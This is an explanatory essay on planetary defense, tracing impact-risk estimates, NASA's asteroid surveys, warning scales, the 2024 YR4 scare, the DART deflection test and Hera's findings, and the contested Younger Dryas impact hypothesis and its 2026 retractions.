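Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy discovered Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 in March 1993. Jupiter's gravity had already pulled it apart during a close pass the year before. Between July 16 and 22, 1994, some twenty fragments hit the planet at about 60 kilometers per second.

At that speed a kilogram carries 1.8 × 10⁹ joules, nine times as much as at the 20 kilometers per second typical of asteroids that hit the Earth. Benford, in *The Big Wham*, writes that the largest fragments were up to four kilometers wide. NASA's *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* put the impact energy in the millions of megatons, several times what Morrison and colleagues thought would cause a global disaster on Earth. *How we track near-Earth asteroids* (Hyman, 2025) says a few fragments struck with 600 times the power of all the world's nuclear weapons and left scars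 larger than the Earth. Amateur astronomers could see the dark marks through small telescopes.

Heidi Hammel, who led the Hubble Space Telescope's visible-light observations of the impacts, later described the comet to NASA as "a sort of punch in the gut." The impacts were good evidence that large collisions still happen and can darken a wide area of a planet's atmosphere. They did little to change estimates of the Earth's risk, because Jupiter is eleven times as wide as the Earth and its gravity draws in far more comets.

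Congress had started to act before anyone knew of the comet. The House had asked for its two studies in 1990, and it held a hearing on the results on March 23, 1993, the same week that the Shoemakers and Levy discovered the comet. In July 1994 the House science committee told NASA to catalog, within ten years and as far as practicable, every comet and asteroid wider than a kilometer whose orbit crosses the Earth's. The comet seems to have prompted this move from requesting studies to ordering a search, and Morrison's group already had a plan for one.

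That instruction came without a budget. NASA was spending about $1 million a year on searches, and Shoemaker's working group calculated that these would find only a quarter of the large objects in ten years. The group proposed a program that would cost $24 million over five years and find 60 to 70 percent of the large objects within a decade. The program needed fewer and smaller telescopes than the 1992 plan because electronic detectors, some developed for the Air Force, had improved so much.

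Officials have since attributed much of the acceptance of the impact threat to the comet. Landis, Johnson and Fast write in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that NASA set up its program "in the wake of" the collision. A British task force, in a report published by the national space agency, BNSC, also listed the collision among the reasons people had come to accept the threat, along with better telescopes and the discovery of craters on the Earth and other planets.

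### Astronomers and weapons scientists

The workshop on stopping asteroids met in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. John Rather of NASA invited many former colleagues from the weapons laboratories and, at the last minute, a few astronomers. Morrison (2003), one of the astronomers, recalled the meeting in a piece about Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and had campaigned for the Star Wars missile defense program.

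The meeting opened with a report by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood and two colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory. *Cosmic Bombardment II. Intercepting the Bomblets Cost-Efficiently* (Wood, Hyde and Ishikawa, 1990) dealt with very small objects. Wood thought that asteroids at least four meters wide struck the ground about once a year and killed hundreds of people a year on average. Morrison and Shoemaker told the audience that the atmosphere stops such objects, and nobody disputed it. The weapons scientists then presented one scheme after another for shooting them down at the last moment. Some astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that the targets were about the size of a ballistic missile. For the largest asteroids, Teller suggested a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet developed.

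The Cold War had just ended, and critics suspected that the laboratories were looking for work. Time's *Look Out* reported press leaks accusing Star Wars scientists of using asteroids as an excuse to revive their jobs. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, replied that the critics preferred to ignore the problem because they did not want to talk about very large amounts of energy. Mike Davis wrote in New Left Review that "the friends of Star Wars" were lobbying for lasers and thermonuclear weapons in orbit. In *Colliding Worlds*, Mellor (2007) extended the criticism to the astronomers. She argued that they had presented the threat as a story that technology must resolve, which drew them toward the weapons scientists and helped make war in space seem legitimate.

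The suspicion about the laboratories was reasonable. Wood's figures were plainly wrong, and the error made thousands of interceptors seem necessary. When Morrison attended a conference in September 1994 in Snezhinsk, a closed Russian city of nuclear weapons workers, he found people openly looking for something else to do. But astronomers, not the weapons laboratories, produced the estimate of 3,000 deaths a year. They had their own interest in new telescopes, and the estimate has to be judged on the number of asteroids and the effects of dust.

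The weapons scientists also gave way on some points. By the spring of 1992 Teller had accepted that small objects were not the problem and that a survey should come first. He still insisted on testing nuclear explosives on real asteroids, because nobody knew how an asteroid would respond to a blast. At a meeting in Erice, Sicily, in 1993, almost everyone else opposed him, including Pete Worden, the Air Force colonel who had organized it. They compromised on a statement that "many of us" thought building and testing defenses could wait until someone found a specific threat.

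The statement, which appears in the Ettore Majorana Centre's *The Collision of an Asteroid or Comet with the Earth* (1993), also warned that a government might mistake a small asteroid exploding in the air for a nuclear attack. Davis reports that something like this happened on February 1, 1994, when a satellite detected a flash over the Pacific and Pentagon officials woke President Clinton. Analysts soon decided an asteroid had caused the flash.

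### Could someone aim an asteroid at the Earth?

Sagan and Ostro's more basic objection to building defenses was that anyone who could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect a harmless one toward it. With Canavan and another astronomer, they calculated that bombs with a total yield of about 60 megatons could, in 2070, steer the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth. Such a chance would come only about once a century among the hundred or so large asteroids then known. If nearly all of the estimated 2,000 were cataloged, someone might need only a few years to find a suitable one. The survey that Sagan and Ostro supported would therefore make misuse easier as well as giving warning of natural impacts.

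Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a natural global disaster at about 1 in 5,000 per century. If a ready-made deflection system was more likely than that to cause one, through a tyrant, a fanatic or a careless technician, it would do more harm than good. They saw almost no downside in waiting to build one, because a survey would probably give decades of warning and later technology would be cheaper and safer. Comets might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought no one had the means to defend against them.

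The argument for waiting is strong when the warning time is long. The argument about misuse is weaker, because Sagan and Ostro did not estimate its probability, calling it only "unknown but probably much higher." A country able to move an asteroid would need large rockets and would probably already have nuclear weapons, which are faster, easier to aim and less likely to destroy the attacker too. Sagan and Ostro answered that the risk of self-destruction would not have deterred Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945. They also doubted that anyone would be watching for explosions 300 million kilometers away.

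The disagreement continues. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* disputes Sagan's warning, while the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2023) considers the first successful deflection test a turning point for humanity's chances of survival. Open Forum's *Planet wars* argues that whether deflection is desirable depends largely on whether activity in space makes war more likely.

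### From 3,000 deaths a year to 91

The estimated death toll fell steeply in the next fifteen years as astronomers tracked more asteroids. Once they have tracked an asteroid well enough to know that it will miss the Earth for the next century or so, it no longer counts toward the risk for that period. The remaining risk comes from objects that nobody has found.

There also turned out to be fewer large asteroids than the Spaceguard group had thought. The planetary scientist Jay Melosh told Discover that the number wider than a kilometer was more like 1,100 than 2,000, and that astronomers had already found more than half. A rough calculation shows what this does to the average. If searches find 90 percent of 1,100, then 110 are left, and

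3,000 × 110 ÷ 2,000 = 165 deaths a year

This estimate leaves out comets and smaller asteroids, so it is only a guide. Morrison and colleagues had attributed about a quarter of the risk to comets, but later researchers thought the comets' share was nearer 1 percent.

Official estimates also fell. According to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, a NASA team predicted in 2003 that the remaining risk would be about 150 deaths a year by 2008, and by 2010 the estimate was 91. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives this last figure, which comes from the astronomer Alan Harris. Among nearly 7 billion people, it amounts to a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million, far below the 1994 estimate of 1 in 20,000. Part of the drop was a correction, since the earlier estimate had assumed too many asteroids. Most of the rest came from the search, so the low estimate is not evidence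 that the search was unnecessary.

The Council's table of expected deaths from various causes also led to a dispute. An early draft included the World Health Organization's estimate that climate change causes 150,000 deaths a year, but the main text of the final report did not. Mark Boslough, a physicist on one of the report's panels, raised the omission in an appendix (Boslough (2010), in *Minority Opinion*). Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* compared the climate estimate with the 91 deaths a year expected from impacts. The two numbers measure different things, because the first is an estimate for a typical recent year, while the second is an average over a very long time in which almost every year has no deaths from impacts.

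## Planetary defense as a government task, 1998 to today

In 1998, four years after the House science committee first asked for a catalog of the large asteroids, Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometer wide, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's. NASA reached the target around 2011, about three years late.

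A December 2005 law lowered the size threshold to 140 meters and gave NASA 15 years to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least that large. In findings reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, Congress justified the search partly by noting that many scientists blamed an asteroid or comet for the extinction of the dinosaurs. The Alvarez team had published that hypothesis 25 years earlier. But the extinction is a poor argument for searching for 140-meter objects, because the asteroid that made the Chicxulub crater was about 70 times as wide.

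The better argument is that much smaller asteroids can still destroy a city. A 140-meter asteroid arriving at 20 kilometers per second carries about 170 megatons of energy. The formula that Morrison and colleagues used for impacts on land gives 2,000 × 170^(2/3), or about 61,000 deaths, assuming average population density. Such an impact would devastate a region without ruining harvests worldwide.

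### How many asteroids are left to find

NASA has found nearly all of the large near-Earth asteroids but fewer than half of the medium-sized ones. The counts in this table come from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

| Width | Deadline for 90% | Found | Estimated left | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 2008 | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 m | end of 2020 | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

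Astronomers estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered largely from how often their telescopes pick up ones they already know. If nine out of ten large asteroids in a new survey are already known, earlier surveys have probably found about nine-tenths of all large asteroids. The method needs corrections because surveys repeatedly detect the asteroids that are easy to see and miss many that are dark or distant. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defense officer, gave a slightly lower figure for medium-sized asteroids, about 40 percent of roughly 25,000. To reach 90 percent, astronomers still have to find about 11,500 more, as many as they have found so far.

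In a 2022 law, Congress acknowledged that NASA had missed the 2020 deadline and told it to keep developing NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids in infrared light. Dark asteroids reflect little sunlight, but the Sun warms them and they glow in the infrared. A telescope in space can also search closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. Congress asked for the spacecraft to be ready by March 30, 2026, "or the earliest practicable date," and said NASA should not delay it to pay for cost overruns on other planetary missions. The March date passed without a launch. NASA had committed only to launching by June 2028 when it approved construction in late 2022.

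The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which opened in 2025, should also speed up the search, although asteroids are only part of its work. Luca Conversi, who manages the asteroid center of the European Space Agency (ESA), expected the new telescopes to make discoveries come even faster, according to an ESA article that SpaceWar reprinted. That had not happened by the end of 2026. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids, but the year's discoveries were running a few hundred behind those of 2025. Most of the known asteroids are smaller than 140 meters, so the total is a poor guide to progress on the 140-meter target.

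### Chelyabinsk and the warning network

The asteroid that did the most damage in recent times was too small to be covered by either target. It was about 20 meters wide and exploded on February 15, 2013, some 30 kilometers above the region around Chelyabinsk, Russia, with the energy of roughly half a megaton of TNT. The shock wave broke windows across the city, and flying glass injured more than 1,000 people. Nobody had seen the asteroid coming because it approached from the direction of the Sun.

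Later that year the United Nations General Assembly endorsed two groups that experts had begun planning before the explosion. The International Asteroid Warning Network brings together observatories and space agencies and issues a warning when an object more than 10 meters wide has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group considers how to deflect larger ones, but neither group can order a country to act.

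In 2008, the US Congress asked the White House science office to work out who should issue warnings and which agency should lead a deflection. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, and a 2022 law required NASA to have the office. It runs the asteroid search, issues warnings and helps the government plan for an impact. A center at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates each object's orbit by finding the path that best fits all the observations, as NASA JPL's *Asteroid Watch* explains.

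Astronomers have used the Torino scale since 1999 to explain such predictions to the public. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with its energy. A 0 means the chance is negligible or the object is too small to do damage, and 8 to 10 are for certain collisions. An object with at least a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth gets a 3 if it could cause local destruction and a 4 if it could devastate a region. The highest rating so far is the 4 that the asteroid Apophis received in December 2004, when it seemed to have a nearly 3 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029.

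The Torino scale says nothing about how unusual a risk is, so specialists also use the Palermo scale, which compares it with the ordinary risk from objects nobody has found:

Palermo rating = log₁₀ [*p* ÷ (*f* × *T*)]

Here *p* is the chance of the predicted impact, *T* is the number of years until it would happen, and *f* is the yearly chance of any impact at least as powerful. A rating of 0 means the asteroid is as dangerous as the background risk, and −3 means it is a thousandth as dangerous. In late November 2026, the object 2026 WM3 reached −3.5 for a possible impact in 2045, and ESA considered even this "moderately high."

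### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The warning network issued its first warning in January 2025. Astronomers in Chile had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters wide, in late December and calculated that it might hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. The estimated chance of impact passed 1 percent on January 27, and two days later the network notified the UN's space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The asteroid reached 3 on the Torino scale. On February 18 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory put the chance at 3.1 percent, and within a week the estimate had dropped almost to zero.

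The asteroid's orbit had not changed. A few weeks of observations fix an orbit only roughly, so the asteroid's possible positions in 2032 formed a long, thin line through space, and the Earth happened to lie on it. If every position on the line is equally likely, the chance of an impact is about the Earth's width divided by the length of the line:

12,700 km ÷ 1,270,000 km = 1%

12,700 km ÷ 410,000 km ≈ 3.1%

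As new observations shortened the line, the Earth took up a larger share of it, until the line no longer included the Earth. Real calculations give more weight to the middle of the line than to its ends, but the pattern is the same. Any asteroid that is going to pass fairly close to the Earth is likely to look more dangerous for a while before it looks harmless. With a 3.1 percent chance of impact, a miss was still about 30 times as likely as a hit.

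Even so, the risk was unusual. An impact would have released about 8 megatons of energy, and the asteroid's Palermo rating peaked at roughly −0.2. This meant it was about 70 percent as likely to hit in 2032 as all other objects of its size or larger combined were to hit before then. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* describes it as the first such case since Apophis, two decades earlier.

Publishing the rising risk estimates may lead the public to take the next warning less seriously, because this one was a false alarm. News reports called the asteroid a "city killer," a phrase that also appears at the start of NASA's film *Planetary Defenders* (2026). But the asteroid was already moving away and would fade from view that spring, and astronomers did not expect to see it again until 2028. If it had been on course for the Earth, withholding the estimates could have wasted years of preparation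 time. The observations are also public, so other astronomers could have calculated the risk themselves.

When 2024 YR4 faded from view, the Moon was still within the asteroid's narrowed range of possible positions, with a 4.3 percent chance of being hit. An impact there would not have endangered people on Earth, but the debris could have damaged satellites and threatened anyone working on the Moon. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that an international team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see the asteroid against stars with very precisely known positions. The asteroid was then more than 20 times fainter than anything telescopes on the ground can detect.

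The attempt worked. Webb measured the asteroid's position to within 50 milliarcseconds (a milliarcsecond is less than a millionth of a degree), whereas the earlier prediction of its position had an uncertainty of 700, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026). *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* calculates that the asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometers from the Moon's center, give or take 800, and rules out any collision with the Earth for the next 100 years.

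### The DART test

If an asteroid like this were on course for the Earth, one way to stop it would be to hit it with a spacecraft years in advance. NASA tried this on September 26, 2022, with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART. The target was Dimorphos, a 151-meter asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The two were then about 11 million kilometers from the Earth, and neither was a threat. NASA chose a pair because telescopes on the Earth could time the smaller asteroid's orbit before and after the collision, which is much easier than detecting a tiny change in an orbit around the Sun.

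The change in speed follows from the conservation of momentum. DART weighed about 580 kilograms and hit at 6.1 kilometers per second, and Dimorphos weighs about 4.3 × 10⁹ kilograms. If the spacecraft had simply stuck to the asteroid, it would have changed its speed by about 0.8 millimeters per second. But the impact also blasted rock back into space, and the recoil pushed the asteroid further. This multiplied the effect by about 3.6:

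3.6 × 580 × 6,100 ÷ (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.003 meters per second

DART hit Dimorphos nearly head-on and slowed it by about 3 millimeters per second. The asteroid dropped into a tighter orbit around Didymos, which shortened each trip from 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes.

Starr (2026) notes in *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater* that NASA's minimum for success was a 73-second change in the asteroid's orbital period. DART achieved 27 times that. But the impact would have shortened the orbit by about 10 minutes even if it had thrown out no rock, so a better measure of DART's success is how far it exceeded those 10 minutes.

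Researchers calculated the factor of 3.6 from the change in Dimorphos's orbit and an estimate of its mass, which depends on an assumed density. If Dimorphos is a fifth lighter than they think, the factor is about a fifth smaller. ESA sent the spacecraft Hera to Didymos partly to measure Dimorphos's mass.

### What Hera found

Hera arrived in November 2026 and photographed the pair from 25 to 30 kilometers away. Dimorphos is a pile of rubble held together by its own weak gravity, and simulations published in 2024 had suggested that DART might have rearranged the whole pile without leaving a distinct crater. Hera's pictures show a crater the size of a sports stadium that flattened one side across its entire width, but boulders elsewhere still lie where DART photographed them in 2022.

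The impact also left Dimorphos tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few meters wide now orbit the two asteroids. Other boulders escaped at high speed. A study described in NASASpaceflight's *Hera observes asteroids as DART reveals more about its destination* (2025) concluded that the escaped boulders had probably tilted the orbit of Dimorphos, and Hera can check whether they did. In January 2027 Hera will release two small satellites to study the asteroid's interior and the surrounding dust (Greenwood, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, 2026).

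These details matter because most of the push came from the rock thrown off by the impact. A solid asteroid or a looser pile of rubble might throw off much less or much more rock, and DART has tested only one asteroid. Hera's measurements should help researchers predict the push on others, but only further tests can show how accurate those predictions are.

DART's result also shows how much warning a deflection would need. A small change in an asteroid's speed alters the time it takes to circle the Sun, so it arrives earlier or later on every orbit. Over many years, its position shifts by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. With a change of 3 millimeters per second, shifting an asteroid the size of Dimorphos by the Earth's radius would take about 22 years. A heavier spacecraft, or several of them, could do it sooner. An asteroid a kilometer wide has nearly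 300 times the mass, so DART would hardly have moved it.

No country has a spacecraft ready to repeat the test on a dangerous asteroid. This is less of a problem if astronomers find the asteroid decades before impact rather than a few years before, which is another reason to finish the search.

### Apophis in 2029

On April 13, 2029, the asteroid Apophis, about 340 meters wide, will pass roughly 32,000 kilometers above the Earth, closer than many communications satellites. Observations soon ruled out an impact on that date, but a small chance of a later one remained. In 2008 Congress asked NASA to seek proposals for a mission that would attach a tracking device to the asteroid.

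Radar made the device unnecessary. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's distance to within a few meters by timing a radar echo. According to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026*, radar observations in March 2021 cut the uncertainty in Apophis's 2029 position from hundreds of kilometers to a few and ruled out the remaining possible impacts, including one in 2068.

This would be harder to do today. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which had observed 802 near-Earth asteroids, shut down after cable failures in 2020. The 70-meter antenna at Goldstone in California has observed 488, but in November 2026 it was out of service for maintenance. A smaller antenna there still works but has observed only seven. Since 2008, U.S. law has required NASA to maintain a radar comparable to Goldstone's.

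ESA plans for its Ramses spacecraft to travel alongside Apophis during the 2029 pass, to see whether Earth's gravity changes the asteroid's spin or sets off landslides on its surface. The NASA spacecraft that brought back samples from the asteroid Bennu is on its way to meet Apophis after the pass.

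## The Younger Dryas impact hypothesis, 2007 to today

Since 2007, a group of researchers has argued that an impact able to damage a whole continent set off a cold period called the Younger Dryas only about 12,900 years ago, when people already lived in North America. Planetary defense programs rely on estimates that such impacts are very rare. Most specialists reject the hypothesis.

The Younger Dryas was a cold period that interrupted the warming at the end of the last ice age. Greenland cooled by as much as 10°C, and the cold lasted until about 11,700 years ago. The usual explanation is a change in ocean circulation. Warm, salty water flows north through the Atlantic, loses its heat, becomes denser, and sinks. Fresh water is lighter than salt water, so a flood of meltwater from the shrinking North American ice sheet could have stopped the sinking and weakened the current that brought the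 heat.

Researchers still disagree about where the meltwater came from and how it reached the sea, as Green, Baldini and colleagues (2025) note in *A possible volcanic origin for the Greenland ice core Pt anomaly*. But similar cold spells interrupted the ends of earlier ice ages, which suggests that the Younger Dryas had an ordinary cause.

### The claims of 2007

Boslough (2012) traces the impact hypothesis to a 2001 article and a 2006 book by Richard Firestone of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and various coauthors. Firestone, West and colleagues published the formal version in October 2007 as *Evidence for an extraterrestrial impact 12,900 years ago*. They proposed that one or more large objects, most likely comets, had exploded over northern North America. The blasts and fires would have killed animals and destroyed their food. They would also have broken up part of the ice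 sheet and sent meltwater into the Atlantic. Meltwater was already the usual explanation for the cold, and the hypothesis added an impact as the trigger.

At least 35 genera of North American mammals, including mammoths, horses and ground sloths, died out late in the ice age. The Clovis people stopped making their distinctive stone spear points around the start of the cold period. At some sites a dark layer called the black mat lies directly on top of mammoth bones and Clovis tools, and neither appears above it.

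Firestone and colleagues argued that cooling alone could not explain the extinctions, because equally severe cold spells had occurred often in the previous 80,000 years without any known mass extinction. This is a good argument, but the earlier cold spells also weaken the case for an impact, since the climate could evidently turn cold without a comet. Hunting might explain why the last cold spell was different, although the team objected that nobody had found kill sites for 33 of the lost genera.

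The team thought that damage across a continent would take about 10 million megatons, the energy of a comet about four kilometers wide. At the rates Morrison and colleagues used in the 1990s, such an impact happens less than once every several million years, so the chance of one in the last 13,000 years is well under 1 percent. Supporters reply that a giant comet may have broken up in the inner solar system and made impacts temporarily more common, but either way the question depends on physical evidence in the ground.

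### Magnetic spherules

Firestone and colleagues examined ten sites of about the right age and found a layer, typically three centimeters thick, with an unusual mixture of materials. It included magnetic spherules, tiny balls that can form when rock or metal melts and cools in flight. The layer held an average of 390 spherules per kilogram of sediment, and as many as 2,144 at Gainey, Michigan. The spherules contained far more titanium than meteorites do, which the team could not explain.

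In 2009 the archaeologist Todd Surovell and colleagues looked for magnetic grains and spherules at seven sites, two of which Firestone's team had also studied. They found no peak unique to the start of the Younger Dryas. Malcolm LeCompte and colleagues re-examined three of those sites and reported in 2012 that the spherules were there. They said that Surovell's team had not sorted the grains finely enough by size or checked them properly under an electron microscope. The criticism was reasonable, but LeCompte's team included Albert Goodyear, who had co-written the 2007 paper, so the check was not fully independent.

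Surovell, Vance Holliday and Eileen Johnson then had two laboratories analyze portions of the same samples from Lubbock Lake, Texas. In *A Blind Test of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis* (2016), they reported few or no spherules at the level where the impact should have left them. One laboratory found a great many spherules, along with nanodiamonds, but in a sample less than 11,500 years old. If these materials can become concentrated more than a thousand years after the supposed impact, finding them at the expected level is weaker evidence of an impact.

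Other melted material, from the early village of Abu Hureyra in Syria, is harder to dismiss. Moore, Kennett and colleagues reported in *Evidence of Cosmic Impact at Abu Hureyra, Syria* (2020) that glass from the site had formed at more than 2,200°C. Other researchers had attributed glassy droplets found there to burning houses, which could not have become that hot. But the high temperature does not establish when the event happened or that anything struck North America.

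### Nanodiamonds

Nanodiamonds are diamonds a few millionths of a millimeter across, and some meteorites contain them. The 2007 team reported finding them inside pieces of glassy carbon. In 2009, supporters reported finding lonsdaleite, a form of diamond associated with impacts, in Arlington Canyon, California.

Tyrone Daulton and colleagues examined carbon from the same canyon in 2010 and found no diamonds. They concluded that the supporters had mistaken clumps of graphene, carbon in sheets one atom thick, for lonsdaleite, which scatters electrons in a similar pattern. Supporters answered that Daulton's group had studied the wrong material, and in 2014 they reported nanodiamonds from more than 20 sites. Daulton's group replied that nobody had a reliable way to measure how many nanodiamonds a sample contained, so the reported peaks meant little.

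### Iridium and platinum

The iridium evidence in the 2007 paper was much less convincing than the evidence at Gubbio. The measurements in whole sediment were close to the detection limit, with uncertainties of 50 to 90 percent. When the team retested samples from nine sites, it found iridium again at only five. It attributed this to small sample sizes, because a single metal-rich grain can change the result.

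Platinum became the supporters' best evidence. In 2013 Michail Petaev and colleagues found a spike of it in Greenland ice from near the start of the Younger Dryas. The ice held so little iridium with the platinum that no known type of meteorite matched. They suggested an unusual iron meteorite as the source, which would be very different from the comet that Firestone's team had proposed.

The timing is also a problem for the hypothesis. Green and colleagues compared the platinum with a yearly temperature record from Greenland ice and found that the cooling had begun about 45 years before the spike, so an impact that left the platinum could not have started the cooling. Three other groups had found a similar delay. Platinum levels also stayed high for about 14 years, whereas dust from one impact should have settled faster.

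Green and colleagues suggested that the platinum came from a long eruption in Iceland instead. Their evidence is weak, since they have not identified the eruption and the closest chemical match comes from a volcano near Tonga. But the delay counts against the impact hypothesis wherever the platinum came from.

*Volcanic forcing of global climate cooling at the Younger Dryas onset* (Nana Yobo, Brandon and colleagues, 2026) misreports the delay. It says that the platinum came 50 years before the cooling and cites *Timing and structure of the Younger Dryas event* (2020), but that paper dates the platinum to about 12,820 years ago and the cooling to 12,870, which puts the platinum 50 years after the cooling.

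*Widespread platinum anomaly documented at the Younger Dryas onset* (2017) extended the evidence to 11 sites across the United States. Platinum averaged 6 parts per billion in the boundary layer, compared with 0.3 above and below it. The paper originally called an extraterrestrial impact the most plausible source. Moore, West and colleagues withdrew that statement in *Correction* (May 2026). They now call an extraterrestrial contribution "one possible explanation" and say that their study does not identify the source.

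Nana Yobo and colleagues measured osmium, a related metal, at a sinkhole in Florida to test for an impact. The ratio of osmium-187 to osmium-188 is high in continental crust and low in both meteorites and the Earth's mantle. It fell from 0.72 to 0.51 at the start of the Younger Dryas. Either a meteorite or a volcano could have caused that drop, but the proportions of the other metals resembled those in volcanic gas, and the ratio was even lower, 0.39, in a layer about ten centimeters below. A series of eruptions explains repeated drops better than a series of giant impacts. The team did not test the meltwater explanation and acknowledged that local minerals might have affected the Florida results.

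### The shocked quartz and Baffin Bay retractions

Shocked quartz would be much stronger evidence than spherules or platinum. The 2007 paper reported none and suggested that the thick ice sheet had shielded the rock below. In September 2025, James Kennett and colleagues reported finding it at three sites in Arizona, New Mexico and California. UC Santa Barbara's *New Evidence of Ancient Cosmic Impact at Key Clovis Sites* called the find "compelling new support" for an exploding comet. The team compared the grains, which had glass-filled cracks, with grains from nuclear tests and known craters. Geologists usually look for parallel bands rather than such cracks.

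*PLOS One* withdrew the paper on February 11, 2026. In their notice, *Retraction: Shocked quartz at the Younger Dryas onset*, the editors wrote that Kennett's team had left out some available radiocarbon dates and that the dates it used ranged over centuries. The team had also not sampled the full depth of sediment, so other levels might contain just as many shocked grains. This gap is serious because rivers and wind can carry old shocked quartz away from eroded craters. The editors did not deny that the grains existed. Eight of the paper's authors disagreed with the retraction.

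On the same day, *PLOS One* retracted a paper about mud from Baffin Bay, west of Greenland, by many of the same researchers. Gizmodo's *New study fuels debate over world-changing comet strike 12,800 years ago* had covered it as possible support for the most controversial explanation of the cold. According to the editors' notice, *Retraction: A 12,800-year-old layer with cometary dust*, experts recognized some of the supposed impact spherules as plankton shells, and the recommended method of converting radiocarbon measurements into calendar years gave dates outside the Younger Dryas. Retraction Watch's *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions* adds that one of the authors had acknowledged at least 43 incorrect references.

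Christopher Moore, the corresponding author of both papers, told Retraction Watch that the core issue was "procedural" and that he would have preferred corrections. *Retraction Over Nuisance Disputes*, a post on Cosmic Tusk, a blog that supports the hypothesis, made a similar argument and correctly pointed out that the editors had not alleged fraud. But the post did not mention the plankton shells, and confusing plankton with impact debris is an error about the evidence itself.

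The supporters' newest evidence comes from old ice exposed at the edge of the Greenland ice sheet. In *Platinum-group elements, shocked quartz, and nanodiamonds in a Greenland ice-margin sequence*, Kennett, Mayewski and colleagues (2026) reported spherules, melted glass and shocked quartz in a narrow layer. They acknowledged that melting and compression make the ice hard to date. They found that platinum and related metals peaked in the sample above the layer, and attributed this to slow fallout. Their title includes nanodiamonds, but in the summary they describe these as carbon particles "previously interpreted as nanodiamonds."

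### No crater

An impact of this size would normally leave a large crater, and nobody has found one of the right age. Firestone and colleagues suggested that objects two kilometers wide could have hit ice two kilometers thick and left hardly any trace in the rock, or that the comet could have exploded in the air. Both are possible in principle, but they mean that the absence of a crater can't count against the hypothesis, so the other evidence has to be stronger.

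The team also sampled 15 of the Carolina Bays, a group of roughly 500,000 shallow oval hollows along the Atlantic coast that earlier writers had attributed to an impact. It found the same materials there but could not say whether an impact had formed the bays. Researchers had already dated some of them to more than 38,000 years ago.

A better candidate appeared in November 2018, when Kurt Kjær and colleagues announced that radar had revealed a crater 31 kilometers wide under the Hiawatha Glacier in northwestern Greenland. The crater looked fresh, and they thought it might have formed during the ice ages. Supporters of the hypothesis thought it might be the site of the Younger Dryas impact. In 2022 Gavin Kenny and colleagues dated sand and pebbles that meltwater had carried from under the glacier. Argon dating of melted sand grains and uranium dating of shocked zircon crystals both gave an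 age of about 58 million years. Hiawatha is an impact crater, but it is far too old to have caused the Younger Dryas.

### One layer or many?

If a single impact left the debris, it should be the same age at every site. The ages of the sites in the 2007 paper ranged from about 12,400 to 13,500 years, though some of these ages were rough estimates. In 2014 David Meltzer and colleagues checked 29 sites that supporters had cited and found that only three had layers reliably dated to the start of the Younger Dryas.

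Supporters answered in 2015 with a statistical analysis of 354 dates from 23 sites. They concluded that all the layers could have formed within the same century, between 12,835 and 12,735 years ago. But overlapping margins of error do not prove that events happened together. In 2020 another team simulated the radiocarbon dates that a single event would produce and concluded that the layers were extremely unlikely to be the same age, according to *Timing and structure of the Younger Dryas event*.

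### Refutation and "premature rejection"

In December 2023, thirteen researchers led by Holliday, a geoarchaeologist at the University of Arizona, tried to settle the matter in *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis (YDIH)*. They listed flawed methods, results nobody could reproduce and omitted evidence. They also complained that supporters had made varied and sometimes conflicting proposals that never became one consistent hypothesis.

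Martin Sweatman, a chemical engineer at the University of Edinburgh, had reviewed the same literature two years earlier and found the case for an impact overwhelming. In *Rebuttal of Holliday et al.'s comprehensive Gish gallop*, Sweatman, Powell and colleagues compared Holliday's 96,000 words to a debating trick in which a speaker makes too many weak points for an opponent to answer. They cited more than 50 sites on five continents with some combination of nanodiamonds, spherules and platinum. In a 2023 blog post, *Holliday et al.'s (2023) Gish Gallop*, Sweatman added that to refute means to disprove, and that nothing in the review disproved an impact.

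Sweatman is right about the word, because missing evidence cannot prove that a comet did not explode over an ice sheet. But supporters have to show that one did, and "some combination" of materials is a loose standard when each of them can have other causes. Moore, Powell and colleagues complained more specifically, in *Holliday et al. (2023): Systematic Misrepresentations of Younger Dryas Impact Evidence*, that Holliday's team had misstated the studies it criticized. Such errors would weaken the review, but correcting them would not establish the ages of the layers or change where the platinum was found.

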